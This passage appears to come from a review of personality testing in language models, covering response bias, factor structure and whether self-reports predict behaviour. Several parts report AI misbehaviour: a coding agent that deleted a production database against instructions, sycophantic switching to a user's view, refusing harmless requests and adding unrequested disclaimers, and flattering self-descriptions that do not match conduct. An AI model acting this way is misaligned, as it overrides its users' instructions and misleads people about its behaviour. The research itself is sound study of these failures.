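| Llama 2, earlier answers visible | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2, one item at a time | 0.85 | 0.29 |
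| GPT-3.5, earlier answers visible | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5, one item at a time | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4, earlier answers visible | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, one item at a time | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 (on the 50-item questionnaire) |

People fail the 0.95 standard too, so failing it does not by itself show that a test is invalid. Personality items rarely fit such a strict model. Fitting people's answers better requires an extra factor for the tendency to agree, but adding that factor produced no solution for any of the models. A hundred questionnaires is also a small sample for sorting 60 items into groups. The table is more useful as a warning about alpha, because Llama 2 had a higher alpha than people even though its answers fitted the five traits far worse.

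Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, ran a similar comparison without characters. They collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models at random temperatures between 0 and 1, and compared them with answers from 365 people in the UK. The questionnaires were the 60-item HEXACO and a 42-item scale of dark traits.

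GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to some items, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark-traits scale, the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were too weakly related to suggest any common factor. On HEXACO, fitting the six-trait model to GPT-3.5's answers produced correlations between traits above 1, which are impossible, and fitting it to GPT-4's answers produced no solution. The six-trait model fitted the human data only moderately, but a less constrained analysis of that data put most items in the expected groups.

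This failure is less damaging than it looks, because the 400 sets of answers from a model differ only through random sampling. As with the values questionnaires, a model with firm traits would leave little variation to analyse. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They assume that a model is like a population from which each run draws a member, and they note that nobody can validate a test on a single individual.

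### Does the same score mean the same thing?

Researchers can meaningfully compare a model's score with a human norm only if the questionnaire works the same way for models and people. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and it holds if respondents with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a person and a model were equally extraverted, but the model took "is talkative" to be about the length of its replies and gave that item a lower rating. The questionnaire would then show a false difference in extraversion.

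Psychologists check for invariance in steps. They first confirm that the same grouping of items fits both groups' answers. Next, they check that each item reflects its trait equally strongly in both groups. They then check that respondents at the same trait level have the same expected rating on each item, whichever group they belong to. The strictest version also requires equal noise in both groups. Sühr and colleagues' test failed at the first step because no grouping of items fitted the models' answers acceptably.

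Human norms are therefore useful for measuring differences between a model's scores, but they do not show how much of a human trait the model has. If a model's neuroticism score falls by one human standard deviation, its answers have moved by that distance on the rating scale. Without measurement invariance, nobody can conclude that the model has become calmer by as much as would separate two people with those scores.

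### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each model as one respondent and ask why models differ from each other. They assume that a rating has four parts:

rating = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The key is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait therefore pushes the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes both the same way. Averaged over many items, the noise roughly cancels, which leaves

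forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint

A model might give raw ratings that average 3.6 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.4 on reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3 + (3.6 − 3.4) / 2 = 3.1, and its bias is (3.6 + 3.4) / 2 − 3 = 0.5. The model is nearly neutral on extraversion and tends to give high ratings. But a researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report a score of 3.6 and call the model fairly extraverted, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would report 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 and call it fairly introverted.

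Most questionnaires fall between these cases. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the score is

score = trait + (1 − 2p) × bias

If half the items on a scale are reverse-keyed, a bias toward agreeing cancels out. The BFI's openness scale has only two reverse-keyed items out of ten, so 60 per cent of the bias stays in the score. A model with a true level of 3.1 and a bias of 0.5 would score 3.4.

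The agree bias that Sühr and colleagues measured is twice this bias, so their figures correspond to 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

### What makes 56 models differ?

The equations also give a test for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the two will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, both means will rise and fall together. Meyer and colleagues turn the correlation into the share of the differences that comes from bias:

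share from bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

Fifty-six instruction-tuned models, 46 open and 10 proprietary, answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO, with each item in a fresh context at temperature zero. The study also used existing answers from 20,993 people. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The table gives the correlation between mean scores on the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

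| Respondents | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 51 models, without those that gave one answer throughout | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, the share due to bias is (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84 per cent in models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9 per cent in people. Across the five traits, the share ranges from 81 to 90 per cent in models and from 9 to 16 per cent in people.

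Five of the models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, gave the same number to all 300 items, so they were bound to look like pure bias. Without them, the formula gives 78 to 87 per cent, so the conclusion hardly changes. The correlations also stayed almost the same when the researchers left out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, so difficulty with words like "not" doesn't explain the result either.

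Some models leaned towards high ratings and others towards low ones, so the bias is not simply a habit of agreeing, although all three models that Sühr and colleagues tested did lean towards agreement. Flattery doesn't explain the bias either, because it would raise ratings on "is kind" and lower them on "is rude", and so count as part of the trait score. The biases were stable within a questionnaire, so they are not random noise. Meyer and colleagues leave their cause open.

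### Is the bias smaller in better models?

Among the 46 open models, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size, and the decline was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which answered the personality items in April 2026, included three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, and models from Google, Alibaba and xAI. Their bias was significantly smaller than that of the open models on agreeableness and neuroticism. Compared with the median person's bias, theirs matched on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was somewhat larger on neuroticism, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

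Meyer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range. They compare each model with the average of all the people because a single person's answers contain noise. But averaging also cancels out biases in opposite directions. If one person leans towards agreeing by half a point and another leans towards disagreeing by half a point, their average has no bias. Each model is therefore compared with an average that is less biased than most real people. The comparison with the median person is fairer, and on two of the five traits the proprietary models passed it.

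The researchers also compared the profile from forward-keyed items alone with the profile from reverse-keyed items alone. For this they added 24 measures of attitudes to risk to the battery and used those that had both kinds of item. On their index of bias, where 0 would mean identical profiles, proprietary models averaged 0.23, open models 0.48 and the average person 0.09. The models were less consistent on risk (0.51) than on personality (0.30), perhaps because they had seen more text about personality tests. The problem therefore extends beyond self-description. For example, the risk battery includes choices between lotteries, where a model that prefers option B will look cautious or reckless depending on which gamble is labelled B.

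### Why a biased scale can look reliable

Bias can greatly inflate alpha on an unbalanced scale. Suppose that bias accounts for 84 per cent of the systematic differences between models, and that noise limits the correlation between two items with the same keying to 0.61. Two items with opposite keying will correlate at −0.41 after scoring. Ten forward-keyed items would have an alpha of 0.94. If five were reverse-keyed, 20 of the 45 pairs would have the same keying and 25 would have opposite keying. The average correlation would fall to 0.04 and alpha to 0.30, although the models' traits and biases had not changed.

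Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation between a scale's items (r = −0.95 in models, −0.41 in people). Scales with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales, the average correlation was close to zero and some alphas were negative. The relationship held in all ten versions of the procedure, which varied whether the prompt included the preceding items, whether the researchers read the answer from text or from probabilities, and the order of the answer options. It was also nearly the same in small and large models.

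Meyer and colleagues list the work of Serapio-García and colleagues among the results that need re-evaluation, but their criticism applies less strongly to it than to other work. That study used the same nearly balanced IPIP-NEO as its main questionnaire, and its tuned Flan-PaLM models still had high alphas. A habit of giving high or low ratings would have cancelled out and left alpha low, so the character sketches must have changed the answers in a way that depended on what the items said. This could happen if the sketches changed a particular trait, or if they changed how favourable the whole description was. The high correlations between traits fit the second possibility.

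The two studies also differ in that one compares characters within a model, while the other compares models with no assigned character. A questionnaire can distinguish an anxious character from a calm one without showing which of two default assistants is more anxious.

### How a shift can be real when differences are not

Zierahn and colleagues studied 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. They also tested the factor structure, and four of the Big Five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. A single favourable-to-unfavourable dimension could produce that result, as could response bias on scales with few reverse-keyed items. Neuroticism scores would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that described itself more favourably would score lower on neuroticism and higher on the other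 traits, while a model that just gave higher ratings would tend to score higher on all five.

The 3 per cent reported by Zierahn and colleagues is the share of all variation that lies between models, and the 81 to 90 per cent reported by Meyer and colleagues is a share of the between-model variation alone, so the findings do not conflict. If both sets of figures applied to the same data, trait differences between models would make up about half a per cent of the total variance. This is only a rough guide because the studies used different questionnaires and models, but it leaves little support for ranking chatbots by agreeableness or neuroticism.

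Zierahn and colleagues also found that scores become more desirable after post-training, and this shift is compatible with bias explaining all the variation between models. Suppose three base models score 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 on neuroticism, and their tuned versions score 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The average has fallen by 0.8 points, but the models differ from each other as much as before. A researcher who studied only the tuned models would see only the small differences between them. If bias caused those differences, the researcher would correctly conclude that it explains all the variation between models, but would miss the 0.8-point fall.

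Bias alone cannot explain the shift either, because tuned models score higher on agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, while a change in bias would move both slightly in the same direction. Given how the BFI's scales are keyed, a rise of 0.5 in a model's bias would add 0.06 points to agreeableness, 0.13 to neuroticism and 0.30 to openness. The rise in openness is more suspect because bias affects that score more than the other two.

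Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, so they did not measure how post-training changes the trait score or the bias. They report that the trait scores of their 56 models lie near the midpoint, which suggests that the favourable profile is modest in models like these. Half of the open models have roughly 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. Presenting items one at a time may also have kept the scores near the midpoint, because many models describe themselves more favourably when they see a whole questionnaire. In some of the robustness runs, the open models also answered with earlier items in view, but the proprietary models saw only one item at a time.

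### Would a questionnaire written for models do better?

Unsuitable items may obscure stable traits in the models, but they are unlikely to be the whole problem. "I like to go to parties", for example, assumes a body and a social life. Zierahn and colleagues assessed five Big Five inventories for content validity, which is how well the items cover and suit what they are meant to describe. The original items failed, and only versions adapted for language models passed. But even with the best adapted inventory, the four traits merged and the models barely differed.

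Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, argue that the difficulty lies in the concept of personality. They set out its six defining characteristics and conclude that models' test answers don't fully meet any of them. Meyer and colleagues are more cautious and warn against concluding that models have no dispositions, because tools designed for people may be unable to detect them.

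Another approach is to drop the Big Five and see which groupings appear in models' own answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave each of 300 new items to 25 models 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 rating items in half of the runs produced five factors: deference, verbosity, responsiveness, boldness and guardedness. These were much less correlated with one another than the Big Five were in the study by Zierahn and colleagues. The largest correlation between any two was 0.38, and guardedness was almost uncorrelated with the others.

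The factors describe how an assistant replies, and assistants more plausibly differ in that than in how much they enjoy parties. However, the five factors explained only 31.2 per cent of the variance in the candidate items. The 375 sets of answers also came from only 25 models, each run 15 times, and repeated runs of one model are not new individuals. A response bias that persisted across runs would look like a stable trait, so the new scales need the same check with forward- and reverse-keyed items as the old ones.

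## Do the scores predict how a model behaves?

So far, Big Five scores have predicted little about what models do in other tasks. One possible explanation is that broad traits predict single acts poorly, even in people. Another is that questionnaires written for people may cover the wrong things for models. Studies from 2026 have tested both explanations. Better-chosen questions helped in some conditions, but no study found a link strong enough for a questionnaire to replace a test of behaviour.

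### What counts as a good prediction in people?

A weak correlation between a model's agreeableness score and its behaviour on one task does not by itself show that the model differs from people, because broad traits also predict specific behaviours weakly in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that in people, a broad trait seldom correlates above about 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while a stated intention to do something specific correlates at about 0.47 with doing it. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 means that someone in the upper half on the trait is also in the upper half on the behaviour 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At 0.47, the figure is 66 per cent.

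The benchmark rises when researchers average over many situations, because the accidents of each situation tend to cancel out. If a trait correlates at r with each of k behaviours, and the behaviours correlate at c with each other, the trait's correlation with their average is

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

If a questionnaire score correlates at 0.20 with each of 12 behaviours, and the behaviours correlate at 0.10 with each other, the score will correlate at 0.48 with the average of all 12. A correlation near zero is therefore stronger evidence against the questionnaire's ability to predict behaviour when the behaviour score covers many situations.

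### Risk, bias, honesty and sycophancy

After comparing base and tuned models, Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models four tasks adapted from psychology. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

- **Risk:** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Bias:** The model pairs words for two social groups, such as typically Black and white names, with positive and negative words.
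- **Honesty:** The model answers factual questions, some of them about invented things, and rates its confidence twice. One score compares its first rating with its accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.
- **Sycophancy:** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score is how often it switches to the user's side.

For each model and task, the researchers estimated how the Big Five and self-regulation scores related to behaviour, then compared the direction of each link with findings in people. About 24 per cent of the links were statistically significant, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Of the significant links, 52 per cent ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Either the scores were related to behaviour in ways that do not resemble people, or the analysis treated repeated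 runs of one model as more independent than they are.

Larger models did somewhat better. When the researchers included every link, significant or not, its direction matched the one found in people 43 to 50 per cent of the time for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, but with 12 models there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would reach that threshold by luck.

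The design also made a link hard to find. Within one model, the scores vary only because of the temperature, the system prompt and random sampling. The analysis therefore tests whether a model is more sycophantic under the settings in which it rates itself as more agreeable, not whether more agreeable models are more sycophantic. As in the factor analyses of repeated runs, a stable trait would leave little variation to analyze.

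### Does a persona change behaviour as well as scores?

Han and colleagues then created larger differences on purpose by telling the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt from earlier research. They tested how well the questionnaire and the sycophancy task revealed which runs had the persona. Depending on the prompt style, the coefficient was between 3.6 and 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and between −0.05 and 0.32 for sycophancy. A persona with strong self-control raised self-regulation scores (2.2 to 2.9) but had no significant effect on risk-taking (−0.14 to 0.20).

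The difference is striking, but an effect on sycophancy as large as the human data predict would also have been small. Suppose the persona raised agreeableness by two standard deviations and the link to sycophancy was causal, with a correlation of 0.20. Sycophancy would then rise by 0.4 standard deviations, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.4. The largest of the three coefficients was not far below that, and the effect was statistically significant with at least one prompt style. The personas' effect on sycophancy was inconsistent, but it was not clearly smaller than the human benchmark implies.

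Other interventions have had clearer effects. When Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned models on dark-triad answers, both the questionnaire scores and the rate of harmful choices rose. In Serapio-García and colleagues' study, assigned characters showed up in the posts that models wrote. A persona may affect the style of a text more easily than a choice about cards or a dilemma.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

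Kocielnik, Han and most of their co-authors on the earlier paper later tried a more specific questionnaire. It uses the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which a person's intention depends on their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Each item is about a specific act in a specific setting, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it is cautious in general.

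Kocielnik and colleagues gave this questionnaire and the Big Five to 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, and tested them on versions of the same four tasks. In the first experiment, they gave the questionnaire and the task in one conversation, so the model had its earlier answers in context, but they didn't tell it to act consistently with them. In the second, they gave the task in a new conversation with the same settings.

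The table shows the average correlation between the specific questions and behaviour. The last two columns show how strongly each measure in the first experiment correlated with the same measure in the second.

| Task | Link in the same conversation | Link in separate conversations | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
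| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the average over all questions was 0.25, or 0.40 without the implicit-bias task. The Big Five did much worse. On the other three tasks, the better of two relevant traits reached only 0.06 or 0.07, and 3 of 88 correlations were significant, fewer than the four or five expected by chance. For neuroticism and risk-taking, the confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.15, which excludes even the modest human benchmark.

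Kocielnik and colleagues describe the 0.40 as human-level, but it comes from comparing runs of a single model, whereas the human benchmark comes from comparing different people. The figure is also higher because it leaves out the implicit bias task, where the correlation was −0.59. The researchers argue that a negative correlation was expected there, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But they also describe the task as a negative control, in which intentions should not predict behaviour, and −0.59 is a strong correlation for a control.

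### Why did the link to sycophancy disappear?

In separate conversations, the models still gave fairly similar answers about their intentions, but their sycophancy was unrelated to how sycophantic they had been when they could see the questionnaire. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation between sycophancy in the two settings was −0.96, so its behaviour nearly reversed. The questionnaire had evidently primed the models, changing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Questions about deferring to others when uncertain can work as a hint to defer, even without an instruction.

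Priming also weakens the comparison with the Big Five. The specific questions describe the coming task and a way of handling it, while a Big Five item about being talkative does not. Part of the specific questions' advantage in the same conversation may therefore come from influencing the model rather than measuring it more precisely.

Of the 11 models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.75, then 0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.38, then 0.66) kept a clearly positive link across conversations. For Qwen3 235B, the only model that had matched people in the earlier study, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

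The links that survived, for honesty and implicit bias, should be interpreted with care because of how the researchers calculated them. Each questionnaire has two versions about different policies, such as sorting words without bias or sorting them by quick intuition. The researchers pooled both versions and adjusted the sign of the behaviour score so that a high value always meant following the policy in that version. For example, a model might show a bias of 0.4 every time, and rate its intention to be unbiased at 5 and its intention to follow intuition at 2. Its behaviour score is −0.4 for the first version and 0.4 for the second. The correlation between intention and behaviour is then −1, although the model did the same thing each time.

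A model like this would also be almost perfectly consistent across conversations, as the models were on implicit bias. Kocielnik and colleagues report that the implicit-bias link still holds in a further check that uses the difference between the two versions, which should remove the problem. They could not apply this check cleanly to honesty because the two honesty policies are not opposites, and they call the honesty result provisional.

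They also tried 30 character descriptions to give each run a stable identity. These made self-reports more consistent across conversations in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task. But they did not restore the link between self-report and behaviour in any model, and the link for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Unstable self-reports were therefore not the main reason the scores failed to predict behaviour.

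Kocielnik and colleagues found that differences in self-reports between models tracked differences in behaviour, so they still see a use for questionnaires in choosing between models. A study of 25 models tested this kind of comparison directly and found very little relationship between self-reports and behaviour.

### A questionnaire written for assistants

Juan Manuel Contreras based the five scales in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* on what assistants visibly do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. If questionnaires fail to predict behavior because human traits do not suit language models, these scales should predict it better. They were highly reliable, with alphas of at least 0.93 and correlations between repeated runs of at least 0.965.

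To measure behaviour, he wrote 20 ordinary user requests that each let a model show one of the five tendencies but did not require it to. Each model answered every request five times, which produced 2,500 answers. Without seeing the self-reports, 151 people rated 300 of these answers, about 12 per model. Three language models rated all the answers.

| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
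|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation with human ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. This is further below the human benchmark of 0.20 than it looks, because each model's score averages about 12 answers and the scales match the behaviours. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, a trait that predicted single acts as well as human traits do would correlate at nearly 0.5 with such an average.

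Unreliable ratings do not explain the result either. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, and people and AI judges largely agreed about which models were cautious, but the models' self-descriptions did not match those judgments. Llama 4 Maverick's self-description was slightly below average on guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Contreras suggests that post-training rewards models for describing themselves as careful, regardless of how cautious they are in practice.

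Self-reported verbosity correlated better with the ratings, at 0.40, which is about 71 per cent of the highest correlation that such noisy ratings would allow. But the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). If the link is real, it has more to do with unrequested extras than with length.

On the responsiveness scale, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. A validation study that used only AI judges could therefore mislead. The difference between the correlations was just significant (p = 0.04) in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons, so it needs replication. Differences in length, formatting and enthusiasm did not explain the correlation with the AI judges' ratings.

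Contreras had also written self-report questions that posed scenarios on the same subjects as the rating items, with four possible responses each. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). The gap between ratings and behavior may therefore come partly from the question format, and not only from a difference between what models claim and what they do. Twenty requests are also a small sample of an assistant's work.

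### Decisions that track traits in people

A task can fail to reveal a trait because it has little to do with the trait. To address this, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) first tested the tasks in *ActTraitBench* on people. In each task, the respondent chooses a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 then rates the answer from 1 to 5 on one facet of a Big Five trait. After three rounds of revision with Chinese participants, the researchers kept 11 tasks whose ratings correlated with people's BFI-2 answers.

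For whole traits, those correlations were between 0.38 and 0.56, well above the usual 0.20. The tasks match the traits closely, which should raise the correlations. But the researchers also revised or dropped tasks that failed, so some of the correlations probably reflect luck. They had not yet confirmed the final set of tasks on new participants.

They then gave the BFI-2 and the tasks to 14 models. In the table below, the model columns show averages of the published scores, and the last column shows the correlation between BFI-2 and task scores across the models.

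| Trait | People: self-report, decisions | Models: self-report, decisions | Correlation across 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.86, 2.72 | 3.35, 2.92 | −0.16 |
| Agreeableness | 3.59, 3.50 | 4.12, 3.51 | −0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.19, 3.01 | 4.03, 3.25 | 0.45 |
| Neuroticism | 2.82, 2.89 | 2.16, 3.18 | −0.42 |
| Openness | 3.74, 3.80 | 4.03, 4.08 | 0.07 |

The models described themselves as more agreeable and much less neurotic than people did, but their decisions were about as agreeable as people's and slightly more neurotic. Thirteen of the 14 models reported less neuroticism than their decisions implied. GLM-5 had the widest gap, scoring 1.08 on the questionnaire and 3.39 on the tasks.

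The close match between people's two scores is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers adjusted the ratings of decisions to follow the distribution of human questionnaire scores, so the human averages had to be similar. A model's higher neuroticism score is also open to interpretation, since a judge may mistake prudence for anxiety when an assistant chooses a cautious option and lists the risks.

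The correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior average −0.03, and none reaches the 0.53 needed for significance with 14 models. Conscientiousness might be an exception, but 14 models are too few to tell.

Yang and colleagues' main measure is the average squared difference between the two scores; they do not use these correlations. The difference was 0.445 for people and higher for 11 of the 14 models, up to 2.170 for MiniMax-M2.5. The measure favours models that stay near the midpoint in both their self-reports and their decisions, which is why Qwen3 1.7B had the smallest difference, 0.189.

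Their persona experiment gives a more positive result than the one by Han and colleagues. The target was a score of 4 for a high-trait persona and 2 for a low-trait one. A model that ignored the personas and gave both the same score between 2 and 4 would miss the targets by an average of 1 point. Across the 14 models, self-reports missed by 0.44 points and decisions by 0.59. Self-reports followed the persona more closely in 12 models, but decisions also shifted substantially toward the targets. The written explanations may help, since a model can express a persona more easily in 50 words than in a number.

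A prompt that had the model list its traits, identify which were relevant to the situation and plan an action consistent with them reduced the gap between its self-description and its decisions by 21 per cent on average. Models can therefore bring their decisions closer to a self-description when prompted to, but this does not show that a questionnaire predicts their behaviour without the prompt.

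### Documented failures

Prama and colleagues compared the flattering self-ratings of 22 models with real failures. Models rated themselves as knowledgeable, yet lawyers have submitted court filings citing cases that ChatGPT invented. Several rated themselves as obedient and careful, yet in April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to run destructive commands.

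These cases show that a model can rate itself favourably and still behave badly, but they do not show whether self-ratings predict behaviour. The researchers did not measure how often each of the 22 models failed, and they chose the incidents because something had gone wrong. A model that rates itself as careful could still cause fewer such incidents than one that does not.

### What would a fair test need?

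A fair test needs many more models, or larger differences between them. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The same calculation for the human benchmark of 0.20 gives about 194. Zierahn and colleagues tested more models than that, but many belonged to the same families and so added little independent evidence.

The questionnaire would need equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. Suppose a scale has only forward-keyed items, and response bias accounts for 84 per cent of the differences between models, as Meyer and colleagues estimated for neuroticism. A true correlation of 0.20 between trait and behaviour would then show up as 0.20 × √0.16, or 0.08, which is too weak for most studies to detect.

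The behaviour score should cover many situations in which the trait is known to affect people's behaviour, and human raters should check any AI judge. The questionnaire and the tasks should be in separate conversations, because the questions may otherwise change the behaviour. Researchers should predict the direction of each link between questionnaire score and behaviour before testing. They should also test people on the same tasks, so that the comparison with people does not depend on a general benchmark from other research.

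Deliberately changing one model would avoid the need to compare hundreds. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) did part of this with an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It looked for internal features that were active in descriptions of high-trait behaviour but not in descriptions of low-trait behaviour in the same situation. For example, the conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of 500 high-trait descriptions and 31 of 500 low-trait ones, and rewording the descriptions hardly changed this. Strengthening or weakening such features shifted the model's choices in TRAIT scenarios and its performance on separate social tasks.

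Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a questionnaire would have revealed those changes. Giving the model one before and after each intervention would show whether its score rises and falls with its behaviour. Researchers could then repeat the test with someone else choosing the intervention, to see whether they could tell from the questionnaire alone which way the model's behaviour had changed.

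## Whose personality is it, and is it more humanlike after training?

A personality questionnaire asks people about themselves, but a language model can write as many different people, so it is unclear whose personality its answers describe. For an assistant with no assigned role, the best candidate is the character that post-training taught it to write as, although prompt wording changes the scores more than we would expect if this were so. Whether post-training makes models more humanlike depends on what "humanlike" means. Tuned models predict people's choices slightly worse than base models do and describe themselves more favourably than the average person does, but the relationships between their traits can still become more like those in people.

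### Four accounts of who answers

One view is that the personality belongs to the network as a whole. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) defends this view, using "personality" to mean patterns of behaviour and leaving thoughts and feelings aside. The paper accepts that an average score is not evidence of personality, because random answers also produce average scores. It relies instead on consistent answers, validity checks and a test in which people judged a model's responses to short scenarios. But the researchers had induced the personalities used in that last test, so it shows that a model can take on a personality, not that the network has one of its own.

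Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot plays whatever character the prompt and the conversation suggest. They compare this to a game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object, so if the user regenerates the final reply, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, many characters remain possible during a conversation, and each reply rules some out. On this view, a base model has no authentic voice underneath its characters. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models and said it was unclear how well the idea would hold after fine-tuning.

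Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, apply a similar idea to assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. They distinguish the Assistant from the network, as one would a character from its author. *An Introduction to Character Training*, from the RLHF Book, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it added "character training" with Claude 3 to develop traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. A high openness score from a Claude model may therefore partly reflect what Anthropic set out to produce.

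The last possibility is that the answers summarise how people in the training text would answer. Speed suggested this to explain why GPT-3.5's scores varied so much over about six weeks of testing, since the model had learned from text by potentially millions of people with different personalities. The model also sometimes wrote that it was answering as it thought a human would, rather than as a character built from positive traits.

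### What each account predicts

The table works out what each account implies for a questionnaire.

| Who answers | Base model | Character assigned in the prompt | Reworded prompt | Repeated testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Already has a stable profile | Scores move, but the network's own tendencies still show | Little change | Little change |
| The trained Assistant | No settled profile yet | The new character partly or wholly replaces the Assistant | Little change | Little change |
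| A character called up by the prompt | A different profile for each prompt | Scores follow the description | Large changes if the wording suggests a different speaker | Little change if the prompt specifies the character closely |
| A summary of people in the training text | Close to the average person | Close to the average for people of that description | Changes about as much as it does for people | Answers vary about as much as people's do |

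Base models' scores on two Big Five questionnaires were almost uncorrelated, which is a problem for the first account. If the network has a personality before post-training, these questionnaires do not detect it. In most tuned models, scores closely followed the trait levels requested for an assigned character, which fits the second and third accounts.

If the Assistant account is right and one character answers every version of a prompt, equivalent versions should produce nearly the same ratings. Schwager and colleagues found that they often did not. One plausible explanation is that post-training specifies the Assistant only loosely on subjects such as parties, so small cues settle the answer. But this explanation makes the account harder to test, because almost any inconsistency could be attributed to a gap in the character.

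Repeating the same prompt cannot distinguish between the accounts. Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating answers to find out what kind of role a model is playing. The answers will vary widely if the model is making things up and stay much the same if it is playing a sincere character. If it is playing a deceptive character, they may also stay the same in one context but change in another, because a deceiver adapts to the listener. A questionnaire score that is identical in 100 runs could therefore come from a settled character or from a role that this prompt always produces. Changing the context is more informative. For example, ChatGPT's worry score fell from the maximum to the minimum when the model was given the whole form.

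If a character takes shape during the conversation, internal consistency should also depend on whether the model rates the items together or separately. Suppose that a base model writes as an anxious person half the time and as a calm person the other half. If it rates "worries a lot" and "gets nervous easily" in separate conversations, a different character may answer each item, so the two ratings will not correlate. If it rates both in one conversation, the same character will usually answer both, and the ratings will correlate. This fits Miotto and colleagues' finding that GPT-3's values looked more human when it could see its earlier responses, although a model that only continued a pattern in its ratings could produce the same result.

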